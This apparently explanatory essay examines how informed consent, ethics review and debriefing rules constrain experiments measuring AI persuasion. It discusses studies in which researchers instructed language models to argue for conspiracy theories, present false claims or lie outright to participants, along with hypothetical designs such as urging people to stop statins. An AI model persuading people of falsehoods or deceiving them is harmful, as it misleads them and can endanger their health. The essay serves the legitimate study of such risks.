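# How Research Ethics and Debriefing Limit the Measurement of AI Persuasion

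## Persuasion experiments and the duties owed to participants

An AI persuasion experiment measures how much a message from an AI system, or a conversation with one, changes what people believe, how they feel about an issue or what they do. The system is nearly always a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the participants are usually volunteers who take part online for a small fee. Researchers have a duty to ask participants for consent, submit their plan to an ethics committee and, if they misled anyone, correct the falsehood afterwards. These duties are meant to protect participants, but they also limit which kinds of persuasion researchers can test and can change the size of the effect they find.

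Developers, regulators and voters all have reasons to want AI persuasion measured. Some developers now report on manipulation when they release a model. Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 3 Pro, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind its results. The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Regulators can hardly judge whether such harm is likely without knowing what a model can do to people. Voters have a stake because whoever controls a popular chatbot could have it argue for a candidate, or for a falsehood, in a very large number of conversations at once.

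### The usual experiment

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the standard design on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays its members to answer surveys. Each recruit passed a short writing test, read a consent form explaining that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model, and gave some personal details. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. The researchers randomly assigned them either to talk with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again and received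 a debrief.

Participants are assigned at random to talk with the persuader or not, so the two groups start out alike on average, and a difference between them afterwards is caused by the conversation. For example, suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars", and half of them then talk with an AI that argues for the closure.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
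|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the persuading AI | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Control | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The persuasion effect is the first group's average answer afterwards minus the control group's, or 52 − 43 = 9 points. The first group moved by 12 points, but the control group moved by 3 without any persuasion, perhaps because explaining an opinion makes people think again. In real data the groups rarely start at exactly the same average, so researchers also adjust for the first answers, which makes the estimate more precise. The 9 points are an average. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or one person in five may have moved by 45 and the rest not at all. The second case would be much more worrying if the AI had argued for something false.

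The measured effect of AI persuasion depends on what the control group does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments on political and charitable topics in which control participants chatted with an AI about something neutral, so any effect of merely chatting cancels out. One outcome was real money given to the charity Save the Children, rather than a rating. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group cards to flip over, and the cards leaned the same way as the AI. Their figures therefore compare a conversation with one-sided reading. On health topics, one version of the AI, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. The AI may still have influenced people, since the cards were also persuasive.

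Some experiments have no untreated control group. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory and compared each participant's belief before and after the conversation. They defend the omission by citing earlier work with the same set-up, in which people who talked with the AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their belief. They also recruited only people who were unsure and randomized which side the AI argued, which helps make up for the missing control group.

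The shortcut is riskier when the AI always argues against the participant. People who give an extreme first answer tend to give a milder second one even if nothing persuades them, and this change looks the same as persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, paired most of their participants with an AI on the opposite side, and they caution that their overall before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion. Question order could also matter. In the original conspiracy experiments, participants set out their evidence for a theory before rating their belief in it, which might have raised the first rating. *Just the Facts* (2026) includes a variation that changes this order to test for that effect, along with a control conversation.

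### Persuasive capability and the measured effect

A persuasion effect is specific to the setting that produced it. Persuasive capability is broader: it is how far an AI system could move people under the conditions someone cares about, such as an election campaign or long-term use of a chatbot. An experiment estimates this capability only for conditions that the experimenters are able and allowed to create.

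Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasive effect varied with how a model was instructed and trained. The effect averaged 8.3 points when the researchers instructed a model only to be as persuasive as it could, and 10.6 when they instructed it to supply facts and evidence. Two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had trained them differently in the later stages. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, but it rose to 15.9 in the conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

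No single one of these figures measures how persuasive AI is in general. The higher figures are more relevant to someone worried about a determined propagandist, though even those come from single conversations of at most ten turns. Someone interested in everyday life has reason to discount them, because Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. However, their own participants could have left after two turns with their full fee, and most did not. Results also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and in 22 of 24 comparisons the Indian results differed significantly from those of one of the other two countries.

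With more money, researchers could narrow most of these gaps by paying for longer conversations, better models and recruits in more countries. Gaps that come from research ethics would remain, because researchers may not seriously harm participants, whatever their budget.

### Three principles and three duties

Modern research ethics grew out of abuses. Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners in concentration camps. In the Tuskegee study in the United States, researchers followed the course of syphilis in poor black men and withheld an effective treatment from them long after it became widely available. A 1974 law created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people, and the commission set out three in the Belmont Report (1979).

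Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence is an obligation to do no harm, to maximize the possible benefits of research and to minimize its possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission warned in particular against choosing participants because they are close at hand or easy to manipulate. This safeguard is awkward for research on persuasion, because the people who are easiest to sway are those whose exposure to a persuasive AI would matter most.

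Informed consent, which follows from respect for persons, is agreement to take part in a study after the researchers have explained what it involves and what its risks are. The commission divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness, meaning that people must receive the relevant facts, understand them, and agree without coercion or improper inducement. The commission admitted, when discussing voluntariness, that "it is impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins". It was referring to pressure on people to join a study, but the same uncertainty applies to what happens during a persuasion experiment.

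Deception in research means withholding facts from participants or misstating them. *AI out-persuades expert humans* used the milder kind, as the researchers did not tell people whether they were talking with a human or an AI persuader. Akbulut and colleagues went further and invented non-profit organisations, to which participants believed they could donate part of their bonus. In authorised deception, people agree beforehand that some facts will be withheld or misstated. For example, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers told the chatbot in its instructions that the participant had signed a waiver accepting possible deception and would learn the correct answers afterwards, and they permitted it to lie outright.

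The Belmont commission did not forbid researchers to hold facts back. It accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions:

- The study cannot reach its goals without it.
- The undisclosed risks are no more than minimal.
- There is an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate, and to give them the results.

It added that researchers should always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. That is hard to guarantee when participants put such questions, like "Were you told to convince me of this?", to a chatbot that has been instructed to persuade them.

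The second duty is to have the study reviewed. A review board, called an institutional review board in the United States and often an ethics committee elsewhere, decides whether a study may go ahead. Its main task, which comes from the principle of beneficence, is to weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to them and to society. The legal tests differ between countries, but many depend on whether the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than that of daily life or routine tests. Large projects may need approval from several boards. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained approval from committees at Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and from a board at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Google DeepMind submitted its experiments to an internal board chaired by independent academics.

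Debriefing is the third duty. After the last measurement, researchers tell participants what was false or hidden, and correct it. The practice varies widely. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment, ended with an explanation of its groups and a reminder that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written text and a compulsory quiz. Costello and colleagues gave everyone who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory a written disclosure and then a second conversation, in which a fresh copy of a model rebutted the false claims one by one. When a board approves a study that misleads participants, it usually relies on the debrief to leave them no worse off. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that the short standard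 notice often fails to do so for political misinformation.

### Why persuasion is an awkward case

In an experiment on whether AI can spread false beliefs, the harm to participants is the outcome being measured, because they come to believe something false. In a painkiller trial, by contrast, doctors can try to relieve pain without causing side effects. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on average when it argued that the theory was true, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The two groups went through almost the same procedure, and chance decided who left the first conversation better informed and who left it worse informed.

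The Belmont commission wrote that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that people may be exposed to a risk of harm while researchers find out. Its members proposed weighing the risk against the benefit in each case. In persuasion research, though, the risk and the benefit tend to rise together. Inducing a small change in belief is easy to justify but teaches researchers little about the dangers that prompted the study. They would learn more from a large and lasting change, but its size and persistence would also make the study hard to approve. Akbulut and colleagues treat real harm to participants as indefensible and work with low-level, ostensible harms instead.

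Consent creates a second problem because telling people that an AI is about to try to change their minds gives them a reason to resist. Orchinik and Rand tested a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48 percent. A propagandist would give no such warning, so explaining a study's purpose more fully beforehand makes it less like the situation researchers want to learn about. If they explain less, they rely more on the exception for incomplete disclosure.

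Debriefing does not distort the main measurement, which comes first, but it interferes with anything measured later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Those participants had already been debriefed, so the figure may differ from what it would have been without a debrief. The restriction is tighter for false beliefs. Before participants left the study, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone whom the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory. They could therefore measure how well the correction worked, but not how long the belief would have lasted without it.

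## How review rules decide which persuasion studies can run

Most American universities judge research on people by the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) contains the wording in force since July of that year. HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, and other agencies, such as the Social Security Administration, have put the same provisions into their own regulations. For a persuasion study, the rule amounts to four decisions:

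1. Does the rule cover the project at all?
2. If so, is the study harmless enough to be exempt from most of the rule?
3. If not, is the risk low enough for the board to let researchers withhold information from participants?
4. Are the remaining risks reasonable, given what the study could teach?

A plan that does not qualify for the exemption goes to a fuller review. Failing the risk test is worse for a persuasion study, because the researchers must then tell participants what they are trying to find out.

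### Who is bound

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which normally includes an experiment that tests whether a chatbot can change people's minds. Studies that fall outside the rule usually do so because of who funds them. A company that funds its own persuasion experiment and runs it with its own staff generally has no duty under the rule to submit the plan for review, although state or foreign law may require it. Universities often apply the rule's standards to all their studies, regardless of funding.

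The rule also does not count authorised operations in support of intelligence, defence or homeland security as research, so an agency that measured a chatbot's persuasiveness during such an operation would not need a board's approval under the rule. The head of an agency can waive the rule for particular research if the alternative arrangements are consistent with the Belmont principles.

Some AI developers have set up their own review boards, as Google DeepMind did for its manipulation experiments. A board under the Common Rule has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution, and members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The institution's officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has rejected. A company outside the rule can choose which of these safeguards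 to adopt, if any, and its executives can keep the power to make the final decision. Some university committees also have little power. The one at the University of Zurich could only advise the researchers who ran a covert AI persuasion experiment on Reddit.

Developers therefore have more legal freedom than universities to test dangerous persuasion, and they get access to new models earlier. Google DeepMind did not use that freedom in its published experiments, since its researchers ruled out real harm to participants, much as a university board would have. Outsiders cannot tell what companies test in unpublished studies.

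### The exemption for benign interventions

Researchers who only ask survey questions can often claim an exemption from the rule. A conversation designed to change the answers is an intervention, so it needs a separate exemption, for "benign behavioral interventions". This is the easiest route for an AI persuasion experiment. A study qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- The participants are adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and to the collection of data.
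- The data consist of spoken or written responses, typed entries or audiovisual recordings.
- The records are anonymous, or their disclosure could not reasonably damage the participants, or a board has checked the privacy arrangements.
- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive.
- It is not likely to have a significant adverse lasting impact.
- The researchers have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.

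The regulation gives mild examples, such as playing an online game, solving puzzles in noisy conditions and deciding how to split a small sum of money with someone else. The rule's detailed requirements for consent forms do not apply to exempt studies, and the exemption does not require researchers to debrief participants.

If the researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the research, the exemption applies only to people who agreed in advance to be unaware or misled. This agreement, known as authorised deception, is optional in many study designs but is a legal condition here. The clause covers only deception about the research. If a consent form explains that an AI will argue for one side and may make false claims, and the AI then invents a statistic about vaccines, it has misled participants about vaccines but arguably not about the study. The board must still decide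 whether hearing the invented statistic is harmless.

A federal advisory committee explained the exemption in ten questions with worked examples, which HHS (2017) published as a learning tool. The committee's advice does not bind review boards, but it is the most detailed interpretation of words such as "brief" and "benign". The committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours within a single day. Most AI persuasion experiments are well within that limit. For example, in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), most of the 616 participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism, in conversations capped at 12 minutes.

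A month-long experiment on how a companion chatbot affects its users' politics would not qualify for the exemption and would need a fuller review, even if each conversation were innocuous. In one of the committee's examples, a nursing home plays music in the rooms of willing patients every night for two weeks. The committee agreed that the music was benign, even over two weeks, but refused the exemption because the intervention was not brief.

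The committee also considered a study using a simulated dating app. Students agree to take part knowing that the researchers are withholding some of the aims and methods. A member of the research team then poses as a possible date and rejects them. The committee refused this exemption too, even though the students had agreed to be deceived, because many would feel shame or humiliation, both at the time and during the debrief. A study that instructed an AI to shame people into agreeing with it would probably be refused an exemption for the same reason.

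The limits on data discourage researchers from measuring behaviour directly. The committee ruled out wearable devices, even free fitness trackers that participants were happy to use. Under this exemption, a team testing whether an AI can persuade people to exercise could ask them how far they had walked but could not count their steps.

### Withholding information when a study is not exempt

A study that is not exempt goes to the board. If it involves minimal risk and belongs to a category on a federal list, the chair or an experienced member can approve it alone, but only a full meeting can reject it. The default is full informed consent, which includes telling people the purposes of the study. To waive or alter consent, the board must find and document that five conditions hold:

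- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study without it in that form.
- The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- The researchers will give participants additional pertinent information afterwards, "whenever appropriate".

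A waiver of consent lets researchers study people without asking their permission. Most laboratory deception requires an alteration instead, which lets researchers ask for consent while leaving out or changing some of the information they would normally give. Radford University, for example, expects researchers to request a waiver or an alteration whenever a study uses deception.

When a board alters consent requirements, the law lets it drop specific items from the consent form, such as the study's purpose, but not the general requirement to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. A reasonable person might well want to know that an AI will lie to them. Under a strict reading, it is therefore easier to waive consent altogether than to approve a misleading form. Boards evidently read the rule less strictly, since universities publish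 routine guidance on approving deception. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, for example, accepts that researchers sometimes need deception to avoid bias.

The condition of minimal risk has the greatest effect on persuasion research. Under the Common Rule, a study meets this condition if neither the probability nor the magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort is greater than in daily life or routine tests. People see advertisements, campaign speeches and conspiracy videos in daily life, so a board can reasonably treat ten minutes of argument with a chatbot as ordinary.

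Comparing a study's risk to that of daily life is harder to defend when the researchers hypothesize that AI persuades far better than anything participants normally encounter. If they are right, the study may exceed that risk, but the board has to decide before anyone knows the result. The benchmark can also change as persuasive chatbots become more common, making the same experiment easier to call minimal risk even though it is no safer for participants.

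Under the Common Rule, a board can approve research above minimal risk if the researchers have minimized the risks and if those risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. But the researchers must obtain full consent and explain whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries. Boards therefore have the least room to permit concealment in studies where the persuasion would be most dangerous. Full disclosure usually leaves a drug's chemical effect intact in a trial, but it can weaken the effect that a persuasion study is trying to measure, because people resist persuasion when they are forewarned.

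When a review board weighs a study's risks against its benefits, it should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research. If a study ranks instructions to a chatbot by how well they change minds, the board can count the knowledge as a benefit, but it should not count as a risk the chance that a propagandist will copy the best instruction.

### When researchers must debrief

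The Common Rule is laxer about debriefing than many researchers might expect. Two other codes are stricter: the American Psychological Association's ethics code and the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022), the national policy for research on people. Survey panels add conditions of their own, such as those in Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?*

| Rule | Must researchers debrief people they deceived? |
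|---|---|
| Common Rule, exempt study | No, although participants must have agreed beforehand to deception about the research |
| Common Rule, waived or altered consent | When the board considers it appropriate |
| American Psychological Association | Yes, by the end of data collection |
| Canada's TCPS 2 | Yes, unless it is impossible, impracticable or inappropriate |
| Prolific | Yes, including people who leave early |

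For exempt studies, the federal advisory committee recommended only that researchers consider a debrief, as appropriate. University rules vary and can be stricter than the federal text. Radford requires debriefing after deception "when appropriate." In Britain, the University of Bath's *Covert and deceptive research and debriefing* requires it for every study involving deception. The University of Oxford's *CUREC Approved Procedure* (2021) calls for a full debriefing as soon as possible and has researchers use their ethics application to explain any delay.

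Under standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. Waiting until data collection ends allows a follow-up survey before the explanation, but a psychologist who had induced a false belief would have to justify leaving it uncorrected in the meantime.

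Standard 8.08, which covers debriefing generally, requires psychologists to promptly give participants a chance to learn what the study was about and what it found, and to make a reasonable effort to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. Psychologists may delay or withhold this information for scientific or humane reasons if they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. On its face, that exception does not cover the separate duty in 8.07 to explain a deception.

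The limit to known false impressions matters more with a chatbot than with a printed message. A researcher who writes a false leaflet knows every false claim in it. A chatbot composes its replies during the conversation, so two participants may receive different false claims, and the researchers will know which ones only if they read the transcripts or check them with software. Frantzi and colleagues told participants the study's purpose, what instructions the model was given, and that such models may provide inaccurate information. That general warning is honest, but participants can't learn from it which claims were wrong.

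The APA's code binds its members, but many people who study AI persuasion are computer scientists or political scientists. The code may also change soon. The APA finished a public consultation on a revision in March 2025, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, part of the programme for its August 2026 convention, still refers to a draft.

Canada's conditions for altering consent resemble the American ones. The risk must be minimal, the alteration must be unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and getting prior consent must prevent the researchers from answering their question properly, not merely inconvenience them. If a design with fuller disclosure would serve the aims of the research, the researchers must use it. Canadian boards must consider the debriefing plan together with the request to alter consent, and they scrutinize a study more closely if it has neither consent nor debriefing. Researchers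 who want to skip the debrief must justify doing so and plan another way to inform participants or their communities, such as through local media.

Canadian researchers must also offer participants the chance to withdraw their data after the debrief, wherever this is possible, practicable and appropriate. These withdrawals can lower the measured persuasion effect if the people an AI fooled most are also the most annoyed to learn of it, and so the most likely to withdraw. In *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021), an experiment on false memories, nine of the 389 people who completed both sessions withdrew their consent after the debriefing. Under the Canadian policy, a board may refuse withdrawal if the researchers show that it would threaten the study's validity.

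### What a survey panel adds

Researchers who recruit through a commercial panel must also follow its terms. Prolific permits several deceptions useful for studying AI persuasion. Researchers may tell people that an AI they are talking with is another participant, misdescribe the topic of a study, or falsely claim that a bonus will go to charity. They must recruit only members who have said they are comfortable with deceptive studies, give a full debrief, and offer a chance to withdraw consent afterwards. People who quit or run out of time must also receive a debrief. In a study with several phases, researchers may continue the deception until they no longer need it.

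Prolific's members agree once to take part in deceptive studies in general. According to Prolific's *What are deception studies*, they cannot tell beforehand which studies involve deception. A review board therefore has to decide whether this general agreement satisfies the Common Rule's exemption, which requires participants to know that they are joining a study in which they will be unaware or misled. Researchers can remove the doubt by stating this in the study's own consent form.

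The panel also bans designs that a board might have allowed. Researchers may not even simulate collecting personal data, for instance with a fake identity check or a page that resembles a bank's, with or without a disclaimer. This rules out the most direct experiment on whether a chatbot can persuade people to hand over their bank details. But Prolific's *Writing the study description and debriefing* calls for an ethics committee's contact details only if the study has ethics approval, so a company without a board can apparently recruit there as well.

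### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI tried to talk believers out of their theories over at least five rounds. One took place within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and the other within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People in one control group debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. In both experiments, participants' belief in their own theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 relative to that group.

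The review board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) deemed both experiments exempt. They fit the exemption because the participants were adults who gave informed consent and typed their answers, and the conversations lasted only about seven minutes on average. The researchers also expected people to leave with more accurate beliefs. They gave a short debrief, which the exemption does not require. The exemption also suited the timing, because data collection began three days after the Trump shooting and few full boards could have met and voted by then.

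Even in this case, the board had to assume that the AI would be right, but in 34 conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered him. Costello, Rabb and colleagues accept that an unfolding conspiracy theory may occasionally be true, in which case an AI defending the official account would spread an error. These risks are small enough that a stricter board would probably still have approved the study after an ordinary review, though it might have asked for a debrief that corrected the model's mistakes.

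### Arguing people into one

If the AI is instead told to argue for the conspiracy theory, the participants are still consenting adults, the conversation is still short and the answers are still typed. The study can also satisfy the clause on deception if participants agree beforehand to be misled. The remaining questions are whether the intervention is harmless and whether it is likely to have a significant adverse lasting impact.

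Whether a study is exempt can depend on whether the board counts the correction as part of the intervention. A board that does can conclude that lasting harm is unlikely and exempt the study, while one that considers only the conversation will see a procedure intended to leave people misinformed. The regulation doesn't specify which reading is correct, so two boards could reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

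Evidence about debriefing can help review boards decide which persuasion studies to allow. Greenspan and Loftus gave people false details about a filmed theft, such as the colour of a woman's jacket. About a week after a typical debrief, some participants still endorsed the false details, but a debrief that named and described those details eliminated the effect. A board could reasonably require this more specific debrief. The result offers only limited reassurance about studies of conspiracy theories, though, because people care little about the colour of a stranger's jacket, while a conspiracy theory may fit their wider view of politics.

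If the board refuses the exemption, the researchers can still apply to alter the consent requirements. They would argue that conspiracy theories are an ordinary part of life online, that full disclosure would spoil the measurement and that the correction protects participants' welfare. In Canada they would need to make much the same case and would normally have to debrief participants. Under the psychologists' code they would have to show that no alternative without deception was feasible. Each argument is plausible, but a board could reject any of them. A board is most likely to approve the study with changes, such as recruiting only people who are already unsure, correcting every false claim and debriefing everyone before they leave.

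Researchers sometimes restrict their studies more than the rules require. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories and wanted to know whether participants would spread them. For ethical reasons, they asked participants to write a mock social media post and rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it, rather than inducing anyone to post such content online. Researchers can correct a participant's beliefs in a debrief, but they cannot reach everyone who reads that participant's post. The Common Rule offers those readers little protection because a review board weighs risks to a study's subjects, and readers are not subjects unless the researchers collect information about them.

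### Urging people to stop a medicine

Suppose researchers want to test whether a chatbot could persuade people to stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol. The study would not qualify for the exemption, even if participants agreed beforehand to be deceived, because an intervention that may lead people to give up a useful medicine is not harmless.

The minimal-risk test covers the magnitude of harm as well as its probability, so the study could fail it even though people can read attacks on statins any day. Even if only a few participants stopped taking statins, one of them could have a heart attack, and successful persuasion would have made participants more likely to stop. A debrief also protects participants less here, because it cannot reverse the effects of missed doses and works only for people who receive and believe it. In the Trump experiment, 32 people in the group that argued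 with the AI dropped out before the end, compared with 3 in the group that debated cats and dogs. A team could send the dropouts a correction, but they might not read it.

A U.S. or Canadian board that judged the risk to be more than minimal could not waive or alter consent. In the United States, the researchers could still propose the study with full disclosure. The consent form would have to explain that the study tests whether an AI can talk people out of taking their medication and that stopping it could endanger their health. Few boards would accept that risk for the knowledge gained. If one did, the warning would probably protect participants so well that the experiment would reveal little about an AI that gave no warning.

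Changing the proposal can make it approvable. The AI could advise on a fictional patient, with participants who do not take the drug. It could urge real patients to keep taking their medicine, which might qualify for the exemption if the conversation were short and the advice sound. Or doctors could recruit patients whose prescriptions they already planned to end and supervise them as they stopped, though this would be a clinical trial with a full review. All three versions remove the danger by removing the conflict between the AI's advice and the listener's interests. Researchers have been able to compare persuasion for and against conspiracy theories, but under these rules they cannot readily make the same comparison for medicines that people need.

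## How informed consent changes the measured effect

The warning in the statin study is an extreme case, but milder consent forms can also change a result. A form puts people on guard, and they also learn from it that researchers will see their answers, so they may concentrate harder than usual or try to be helpful. They can also refuse to take part, and people who refuse may be easier or harder to persuade than people who accept.

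### The awareness term and the selection term

Suppose researchers want to know how far a chatbot would move the adults of a country who did not know that it was trying to persuade them. Call this effect U. The experiment measures M, the effect on volunteers who know what the consent form told them. The gap between M and U depends on a further effect, V, which is how far the chatbot would have moved those same volunteers if they had been unaware. An ordinary experiment never observes V, but it splits the error into two parts:

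M − U = (M − V) + (V − U)

M − V is the awareness term, the change in the effect that comes from what volunteers know. V − U is the selection term, the difference between volunteers and the whole population when both are unaware. A negative term means that the experiment understates the effect. With invented numbers, in points on a 100-point scale:

| | Terms add up | Terms cancel |
|---|---|---|
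| M: volunteers, informed | 6 | 9 |
| V: same volunteers, unaware | 9 | 12 |
| U: whole population, unaware | 12 | 9 |
| Awareness term (M − V) | −3 | −3 |
| Selection term (V − U) | −3 | +3 |
| Total error (M − U) | −6 | 0 |

When the terms add up, the experiment measures only half of the true effect. When they cancel, the result is correct only by luck, and a better design could make it less accurate. For example, researchers who kept the volunteers unaware would remove the awareness term and report 12 points, although the true figure is 9.

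The selection term also depends on how many people would take part. If a share p of the population would volunteer, and R is the effect on everyone else, then U = pV + (1 − p)R, and the selection term equals (1 − p)(V − R). In the left-hand column, if a quarter of the population would volunteer, the effect on everyone else must be 13 points, because 0.75 × (9 − 13) = −3. Few adults belong to a survey panel, so p is small in most AI persuasion experiments, and almost all of the difference between volunteers and non-volunteers enters the estimate.

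Informed consent distorts the measured effect only if it changes how much the conversation persuades people or who takes part. If it shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, the shift cancels out in the comparison with the control group.

### Warnings of persuasion

Psychologists have studied forewarning since the early 1960s, typically by telling people that a speaker was about to argue against their views. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined 17 comparisons between people who were warned before receiving a persuasive message and people who received it without a warning. Those who were warned changed their views by 0.38 standard deviations less (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

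The messages still had some effect after a warning. Across seven studies, people who received both ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who received neither. Adding this to the warning's effect of 0.38 suggests that an unannounced message would have moved people by about 0.59, and that the warning removed a little under two-thirds of this. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from sets of studies that only partly overlap. The studies were also small, with fewer than 100 people receiving the warning in all but one of the 17.

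The effect of warnings depended heavily on whether the topic mattered to participants. Six experiments varied this, for instance by telling students that their university would introduce a new exam soon or only in the distant future. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered and by almost nothing when it did not. The resistance disappeared when researchers distracted people between the warning and the message, presumably because they had no chance to prepare counterarguments. The effect of a consent form's warning may fade in the same way if participants then spend ten minutes answering questions about their age, income and personality.

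Wood and Quinn also found that people who had received a warning but not yet the message moved towards the announced position by 0.37 standard deviations, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later. If a consent form states which side the AI will take and participants give their first rating after reading it, they may already have moved, in which case a before-and-after comparison will understate the conversation's effect. A randomized control group largely avoids this error because its members read the same form. Researchers can also leave the AI's position off the form. In three studies, warnings that named only the topic had no reliable effect on people's views before the message.

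The newer tests use conversations with AI. The 48 percent reduction that Orchinik and Rand found combines two experiments. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and a general warning that the AI might try to persuade them reduced the change in their views by 1.8 points. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, a borderline significant result. Some people in the second experiment were also told which side the AI would argue for, and for them the reduction was 3.5 points. If the difference between the two warnings is really that small, researchers gain little by withholding the AI's position once they have said that it may try to persuade.

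Everyone in both experiments had given informed consent, including the people who saw no warning, so Orchinik and Rand measured what an explicit warning adds to an ordinary consent form. The form may have put some people on guard too. If it did, the full effect of awareness is larger than their figure.

*Just the Facts*, in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, reports much less resistance. Belief fell by 9.1 points among the 132 people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 10.9 points among the 333 who did not. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the estimated range for the warning's influence runs from reducing the AI's effect by 6.1 points to increasing it by 2.5. A reduction of about half is near the edge of that range, and under the study's statistical model there is at least a 97 percent probability that the warned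 group kept half of the effect or more. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either.

The two results may differ because the AIs argued about different kinds of topics. Someone who learns that an argument about family values is one-sided can reasonably discount it, but a specific fact about how a building collapsed is relevant whatever the speaker's motive. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to avoid evidence and reasoning, so most of the AI's usual effect came from the facts. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. The explanation would be more convincing if one experiment gave the same warning on both kinds of topics.

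It also doesn't show what happens when the AI's facts are false. Warned people might check false claims more carefully, or might accept them as readily as true ones.

### Warnings of deception

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants read in the consent form that the study required some deception and that they would receive a full debriefing. They answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each. When participants never learned whether their answers were right, an adviser with a record of arguing for wrong answers persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for an adviser with a perfect record. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21 percent for the bad adviser and 67 percent for the good one.

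Feedback taught people to distrust their adviser, but agreeing to possible deception evidently did not. Because everyone read the same consent form, the experiment can't show how often the bad adviser would have succeeded without the warning of possible deception. The same limit applies to the consent warning that Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave before their AI argued for conspiracy theories.

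The most direct test would randomize the consent form. Half of the recruits would read that the study is about opinions, and half that an AI will try to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand and *Just the Facts* ran similar tests, but they varied what people were told after they had agreed to take part. Randomizing the form would also deter some people from the franker version, so the two groups would differ in who took part as well as in what they had read. Researchers could separate these effects by recruiting everyone with the vaguer form, then giving a random half the franker one and another chance to leave. The number who left would show how much the wording affects who takes part. If few did, the difference between the remaining groups would be close to the effect of the extra information.

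### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

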